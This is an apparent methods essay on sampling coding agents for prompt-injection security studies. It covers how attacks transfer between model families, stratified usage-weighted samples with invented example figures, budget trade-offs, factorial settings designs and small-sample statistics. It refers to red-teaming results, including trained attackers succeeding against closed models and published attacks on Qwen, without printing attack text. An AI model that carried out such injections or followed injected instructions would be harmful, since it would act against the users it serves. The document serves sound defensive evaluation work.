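A real attacker can also change the text. CAISI notes that attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets and defences. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Climbing the Hill* that existing automated methods never succeeded against two recent OpenAI models, but their own attacker, which was trained differently, often did.

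Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that hadn't worked on any closed model, and Dziemian's blog post describes them as safe to publish for that reason. They are less dangerous than attacks known to work on closed models, but the replay doesn't rule out that some might succeed on a second try or if someone adapted them.

### What transfer means for a leaderboard sample

If attacks found on top-ranked agents often work on other agents too, a small sample of top-ranked agents would be enough to support the limited claim that a weakness also exists in other agents. For example, if attacks found on three leading agents also work on lower-ranked agents from several developers, testing seven more leading agents would add little support for that claim. To estimate how common successful attacks are among the other agents, researchers would still need to test those agents directly, with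 attacks they didn't select for having worked before.

However, the leaderboard may not include the most useful models for developing attacks. Attacks transferred best from models that were hard to attack, and a high task score doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to attack. A researcher who developed attacks only on capable but vulnerable models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro would find many that work on those models, but could learn almost nothing about Opus.

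Attacks transfer unevenly between agents, which is a reason to add agents from other model families before adding more from the same one. The second competition's results would look very different without the three Claude models, and the optimised attacks on Qwen would look far more general if every target had been a Qwen model. Accidental flaws in generated code involve no attack to replay, so a researcher has to give the other agents the same coding tasks and examine the code they write.

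## How to choose a representative set

To estimate how common a weakness is in a group of agents, a researcher has to test a representative sample of that group. Survey statisticians have standard methods for choosing one. The following example illustrates these methods with a list of 40 coding agents. The agents, their usage figures and their test results are invented.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often prompt injections succeed against coding agents. Before choosing agents to test, she has to decide which agents the question covers, at what time and settings, and what to average over. She chooses the one-shot rate for a fixed set of 100 attacks, at each product's default settings, averaged over the work that professional developers did with coding agents in September 2026.

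If she wanted to know how a typical product behaves, she would count every product equally instead.

### Listing the agents

The sampling frame should combine several lists, because each one leaves out different agents. The researcher finds 22 of her agents on a leaderboard. A usage survey adds 10 whose developers never submitted them to it, and a public register adds another 8.

The AI Agent Index is one existing register. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened 95 candidates for its second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and kept 30. An agent had to work with little supervision, choose its own tools and be available to the public. It also needed a sign of importance, such as 20,000 stars on GitHub or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The index has 45 fields for each agent, including its backbone models, approval requirements and sandboxing.

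Thirteen of the 30 agents in the index are business products such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which a ranking of bug-fixing agents would probably miss. But the index leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so a researcher studying coding agents can't rely on it alone. The index describes the market on 31 December 2025, and the project's *Further Details* page says it may omit some agents that qualify.

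For each of her 40 agents, the researcher records the backbone model's family, the harness, the leaderboard rank if there is one, how she can get access, and the version and release date. The backbone and harness can both affect security. The ranks let her check afterwards whether rank predicted the results. The access notes show which agents she may be unable to test, such as those sold only to large companies.

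Some entries will be blank. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 entries, and they distinguish these from features they confirmed an agent lacks. Similarly, agents with undisclosed backbone models should go in a separate group, because guessing could put them in the wrong family.

### Finding out which agents people use

Usage figures are harder to find than the names of popular agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 39% used Claude Code at work in May–July 2026, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% Codex and 12% Cursor. These percentages count users and overlap, so they aren't shares of work. They also change quickly. Claude Code and Cursor had 18% each in January, so a researcher using those figures would have given them equal weight, but by the summer Claude Code had more than three times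 as many users as Cursor. JetBrains sells competing tools, so its figures are worth checking against another source, although it adjusted the results for respondents' familiarity with its products.

Public code is another source, because some agents sign their changes or leave configuration files behind. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for these traces in 12,794 recent projects and estimated that 72% to 76% had used an agent. However, more than a quarter of the projects with agent files had no changes that the researchers could attribute to an agent, so some agent work probably goes undetected. Simple counts can also be too high, because they may include false positives and count one project several times (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026).

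The two kinds of source can give very different weights. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 1,805 recent public pull requests and found visible signs of an agent in 21% of them and of Claude Code in 19.4%. Claude Code thus accounts for about 92% of the pull requests with a visible sign of an agent. In the JetBrains survey, it accounts for about 35% of mentions of the seven products with published figures. Part of the gap may come from differences in how often agents sign their work. A researcher should therefore calculate her results with more than one set of weights.

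### Drawing the sample and weighting the results

The researcher can run 1,200 attempts, which she divides equally among 12 agents. Four of the 40 agents do 60% of the work, so she includes all four. A simple random draw of 12 agents would include none of them 22% of the time.

She draws the other eight at random from the two less-used groups. Within each group, half the agents use backbone models from one family, a quarter use models from a second family and a quarter use models from other families. She treats these subgroups as strata, drawing two agents from the first and one from each of the others. An agent in the middle group has a one in three chance of being chosen, and an agent in the least-used group has a one in six chance. She publishes the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. If she can't access a chosen agent, she draws a replacement from the same stratum and reports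 the change.

| Group | Agents on the list | Share of use | Agents tested | Successful attacks out of 100, by agent | Group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 4 | 60% | 4 | 2, 1, 4, 1 | 2% |
| Middle | 12 | 30% | 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 10% |
| Least used | 24 | 10% | 4 | 10, 20, 40, 50 | 30% |

To estimate the overall rate, she multiplies each group's rate by its share of use:

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.2%.

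If she had tested only the most-used group, she would have reported 2%. The least-used agents do a tenth of the work but contribute 3 of the 7.2 percentage points.

If every product on the list counted equally, the rate would be (4 × 2% + 12 × 10% + 24 × 30%) / 40 = 21.2%, which is the right answer to the question about a typical product. The plain average of the 12 tested agents, 14%, is not the right answer to either question because it depends on how many agents she happened to test from each group.

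The calculation is accurate only if the agents in each of the two less-used groups do about the same amount of work as each other. If they don't, she should also weight the agents in each group by use. The four most-used agents do 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all the work, and weighting them this way still gives 2%.

The standard error of the 7.2% estimate is about 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 4.5% to 10%. That interval is valid only if the usage shares are exact. If the true shares were 80%, 15% and 5%, the estimate would fall to 4.6%, and if they were 40%, 40% and 20%, it would rise to 10.8%. Poor usage data can therefore cause as much error as the small number of agents.

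To follow changes over time, she could retest the same core agents each year and redraw the rest from a new list. This adapts a suggestion by Abdelnabi and colleagues to keep a stable set of benchmark tasks for comparison and add a regularly updated set.

### Other ways to choose agents

Stratified sampling suits estimates of how common a problem is. Other methods are better for other purposes.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
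|---|---|---|
| Top k on a leaderboard | Describing the leading agents | Leaves out lower-ranked and unlisted agents |
| Simple random sample | Estimating an average in which every listed agent counts equally | Can miss the most-used agents |
| Stratified random sample | Estimating rates for the population and its main groups | Needs a good list, and usage data if the claim is about use |
| Maximum variation | Discovering different kinds of failure | Over-represents unusual agents |
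| Clustering | Covering the main types of agent cheaply | Clusters may not match differences in security |
| Worst-case search | Finding a very insecure agent or setting | Gives no average |

In a worst-case search, a researcher keeps trying agents and settings to find the highest attack success rate. The rate found this way is partly due to luck. If 12 agents all had a true rate of 10% and each faced 100 attacks, the highest measured rate would average about 15%. The researcher should therefore retest the apparent worst agent with new attempts before reporting its rate.

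Clustering and maximum variation are both ways to get a varied sample, but they can select different agents. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which is about combining language models' forecasts, groups models by how they reason on test tasks. One of its strategies picks the medoid of each cluster, which is the most typical model in it, while another picks models that differ as much as possible. In a security study, medoids would better show how each type of agent usually behaves, while the models chosen for their differences would be more likely to reveal an unexpected failure. The medoid strategy also counts each cluster once, however many models it contains, which would bias an estimate of an attack success rate unless the researcher weighted the clusters by use.

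Meta uses clustering to choose which advertising models to test changes on. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with hundreds of models that predict how people will respond to adverts. Testing every proposed improvement on every model would take too many resources, so the engineers group the models into clusters by six attributes: the stage of ranking, the model's size, its hardware, the outcome it optimises for, the part of the product where it runs, and restrictions on its data. They test one model from each cluster.

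Liu and colleagues compared several strategies for selecting this representative set. They applied 15 proposed techniques to each candidate set and to a separate group of models, then compared the average improvements. The improvements in the best set correlated with those in the separate group at r = 0.805, so techniques that helped the best set more also tended to help the separate group more.

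That figure is probably optimistic because it is the highest of several. With only 15 techniques, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.93, and that doesn't account for picking the highest figure. The method is also unproven for agent security. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately one company's models made predictions, and the six attributes that matter there may have no equivalent for agents.

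Security researchers could run a similar check by choosing a set of agents using one group of attacks, then testing whether the set's results on new attacks predict those of agents outside the set. They should compare the actual rates as well as the correlation, because the correlation would be perfect even if the chosen agents' rates were always half those of the others.

Meta also has a rule that engineers accept a technique only if it improves the weighted average and makes no more than 10% of the representative models noticeably worse. This rule would be useful for testing defences, because a defence against prompt injection could lower the average attack success rate while making some agents easier to attack.

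### How to spend a fixed budget

A researcher with a fixed number of attempts has to choose between testing more agents and testing each one more thoroughly. Suppose she draws m agents at random from a large population, makes n attempts on each and gives them equal weight. The standard error of the average attack success rate is

√(σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (mn)).

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the true rates across agents, and σ_w is the standard deviation of outcomes across attempts on the same agent. Adding attempts per agent shrinks only the second term, while adding agents shrinks both.

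The table uses a σ_b of 0.15 and a σ_w of 0.45, with 1,200 attempts in total.

| Agents | Attempts per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0.076 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.030 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.023 |

Testing 12 agents instead of four cuts the standard error by about 40% without any extra attempts. Keeping four agents and tripling the attempts to 3,600 would reduce the standard error only from 0.076 to 0.075.

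Each new agent also takes time to install and connect to the test. If set-up has a fixed cost, the most efficient number of attempts per agent is

n = (σ_w / σ_b) × √(set-up cost per agent / cost per attempt).

If set-up costs $200 and an attempt costs $2, this gives 3 × √100 = 30 attempts per agent. A budget of $5,200 would then cover 20 agents, with a standard error of about 0.038. The same budget would cover four agents with 550 attempts each, but the standard error would be about 0.076.

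The formula assumes that all attempts are independent, but agents usually face the same attacks, so the researcher needs varied attacks as well as varied agents.

There is reason to try more attacks before repeating the same ones. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites an analysis of a different kind of model evaluation, in which going from one repeat to 20 raised the generalisability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. It also cites work arguing for repeated sampling, because a single response can miss rare behaviour. A sensible compromise is to try most attacks once and repeat a random subset many times, which also gives an estimate of the any-of-k rate.

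### Which settings to vary

A study should test every agent at the settings the study's claim is about, often the product defaults, and vary a few other settings that could plausibly affect security. Testing every combination quickly multiplies the number of tests, since four settings with two values each give 16 combinations per agent.

The simplest alternative is to start from the defaults and change one setting at a time, which needs only five configurations. This shows what happens to a user who changes one setting, but it can't reveal interactions between settings.

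A half design uses eight of the 16 combinations. In this example, it uses every combination in which an even number of settings differ from the default, including the default itself.

| Run | Approval prompts | Internet access | Reasoning effort | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | default | default | default | default |
| 2 | changed | default | default | changed |
| 3 | default | changed | default | changed |
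| 4 | changed | changed | default | default |
| 5 | default | default | changed | changed |
| 6 | changed | default | changed | default |
| 7 | default | changed | changed | default |
| 8 | changed | changed | changed | changed |

To estimate the effect of a setting, the researcher compares the four runs in which it is changed with the four in which it isn't. Every comparison uses all eight runs. With 800 attempts and a σ_w of 0.45, the standard error of each effect is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 5.0 points if she changes one setting at a time and divides the attempts equally. The effect is an average over different values of the other settings, so it may differ from the effect of changing only that setting.

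The saving comes at a price, because the half design confuses three pairs of interactions:

- approval prompts × internet access with reasoning effort × memory
- approval prompts × reasoning effort with internet access × memory
- approval prompts × memory with internet access × reasoning effort.

For example, in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, approval prompts and internet access are either both at their defaults or both changed, and the same is true of reasoning effort and memory. If attacks succeed unusually often in those four runs, the researcher can't tell which pair is responsible. She might reasonably suspect the first pair, because an agent that can reach the internet without asking for approval could upload a file unnoticed. To confirm it, she would have to run the other eight combinations.

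The design also cannot separate each setting's own effect from the three-way interaction of the other three. Such interactions are often small, but they may not be.

The researcher doesn't need to run the whole design on every agent. She could test all 12 agents at their default settings and run the other seven combinations of settings on only three of them, which would mean 33 agent-setting combinations instead of 96. The three should have different harnesses, because a setting's effect may depend on the harness.

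Models and harnesses can interact strongly, so a study that compares them should run each chosen model in each chosen harness. On CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran eight of their 11 models in the OpenCode harness but ran Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each in a different one. Claude scored highest, but its one-point lead over Muse Wonder, which ran in OpenCode, could come from either the model or the harness.

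### Statistics for a small number of agents

A claim about agents in general needs an analysis that treats each agent as one unit of the sample. The simplest approach is to calculate one rate per agent and analyse those rates.

The standard deviations in the budget example imply a correlation of 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.45²) = 0.1 between two attempts on the same agent. The effective size of a sample of n attempts with correlation r is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), so 100 attempts on one agent give about as much information as nine independent attempts, and all 1,200 attempts on the 12 agents give about as much as 110.

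A small sample also needs wider confidence intervals, because the researcher has only a few agents from which to estimate how much agents vary. The usual multiplier for a 95% interval, 1.96, is too small. The t distribution gives 2.20 for 12 agents and 3.18 for four. With these multipliers, the margins of error are about 10 percentage points for 12 agents and 24 for four, rather than 9 and 15.

More complicated statistical models don't remove the problem. Didenko and colleagues note that standard corrections for clustered data work best with at least about 50 clusters. In a study of 11 to 20 AI models, where each model is a cluster, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

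With very few agents, some comparisons can't reach statistical significance. Suppose a researcher uses a permutation test to compare attack success rates between three agents that ask for approval and three that don't. The test calculates how often a random division of the same six rates would produce a difference at least as large as the one she observed. There are only 20 ways to divide six agents into two labelled groups of three, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The result can't reach the usual 5% threshold, no matter how many attacks she runs.

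Comparing every agent with every other raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing each of the six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which reduced that rate to about 4%. The Holm correction is less strict: it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it for each larger one and stops at the first that fails. Tukey's test is another option when every model answers the same independent questions.

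Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. In a mixed model, which accounts for both the subject and the individual question, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. A difference that depends on the choice between reasonable methods is weak evidence for a ranking.

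Comparing every pair of twelve agents takes 66 tests, which puts the Bonferroni threshold below 0.1%. It makes more sense to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as the most-used group against the least-used one. These methods help with comparisons between the tested agents, but they don't make those agents representative of others.

### The cost objection

Researchers can test more agents on a limited budget by using patches that have already been published. Sajadi and colleagues could not afford to run AutoCodeRover on the 19,000 issues in SWE-bench's training set, which would have cost more than $13,000 at its reported cost of $0.70 per issue. They instead used agents' published patches for the smaller test set.

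The cost is a good reason not to run an agent on 19,000 issues, but a weaker reason to test only a few agents. At $0.70 per attempt, the same money would pay for 19 agents to work on 1,000 issues each. If 0.13% of patches had a confirmed vulnerability, the rate for the three agents other than OpenHands, either plan would find about 25 affected patches. Across 19 agents, that would be too few to rank them but enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate, whereas testing one agent would only measure that agent's rate.

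Prices vary a lot between agents, and lower-ranked ones are often cheaper. CWE-bench (Gonzalez-Pumariega et al.) reports average costs per attempt from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.87 for GPT-6 Astra. The four highest-scoring agents cost about $3.04 per attempt on average, and the other seven about $1.06. A sample that includes lower-ranked agents could therefore cost less in model fees than a sample of the same size drawn from the top.

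Researchers can also save money by using fewer tasks. CWE-bench has 100 public tasks and 150 held-out ones, and the agents ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Running all 11 agents once on the public tasks would cost about $2,000, a tenth of the full test's cost. However, the leading agent differed between the two sets, so the smaller test would be less useful for identifying the best agent.

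Adaptive testing can also reduce the number of tasks needed. In *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), software chooses tasks that are likely to be informative given the agents' earlier results, much as some exams adjust their questions to the candidate. Across nine models and two harnesses, this method used up to 29.5% fewer tasks than the baselines and gave comparable estimates of the agents' ability to find and repair vulnerabilities. If agents attempt different tasks, their raw success rates are not directly comparable, so the researcher needs a statistical model to put the agents on one scale.

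When even a reduced test costs too much, the researcher can narrow the claim to the agents she was able to test.

### When a leaderboard sample is enough

Top-ranked agents are the right sample when the claim is about top-ranked agents, or when one confirmed failure is enough to prove the claim. They are also a reasonable first choice for a new test of security skill if the ranking measures a closely related skill.

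A leaderboard sample can also support a claim about agents in general use if the tested agents do nearly all the work. Suppose they do a share s of it and have an average attack success rate of a. Even if nothing is known about the other agents, the overall rate must be between

s × a and s × a + (1 − s).

If the tested agents do 95% of the work and attacks on them succeed 2% of the time, the overall success rate is between 1.9% and 6.9%. That may be precise enough for many purposes. If they do only 60% of the work, the range is 1.2% to 41.2%, and the researcher needs to test some of the other agents. This calculation ignores sampling error in the measured rate and assumes the test used the settings people actually use.

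### What a study should report

- The exact claim, including the target population, the dates it covers and the unit being averaged over.
- The lists that made up the sampling frame, when the researchers collected them and which agents they left out.
- How the researchers chose each agent, including any they chose for cost or convenience and any replacements.
- The backbone model, harness, version, settings and test date for each agent.
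- The weights, where they came from and how the result changes under other plausible weights.
- The number of different attacks or tasks, the number of attempts at each, and how the researchers counted successes.
- Results for each agent, including the worst result and the variation between repeated runs.
- An interval that treats agents as the sampled units, if the claim extends beyond the tested agents.
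- The number of comparisons and any correction for them.
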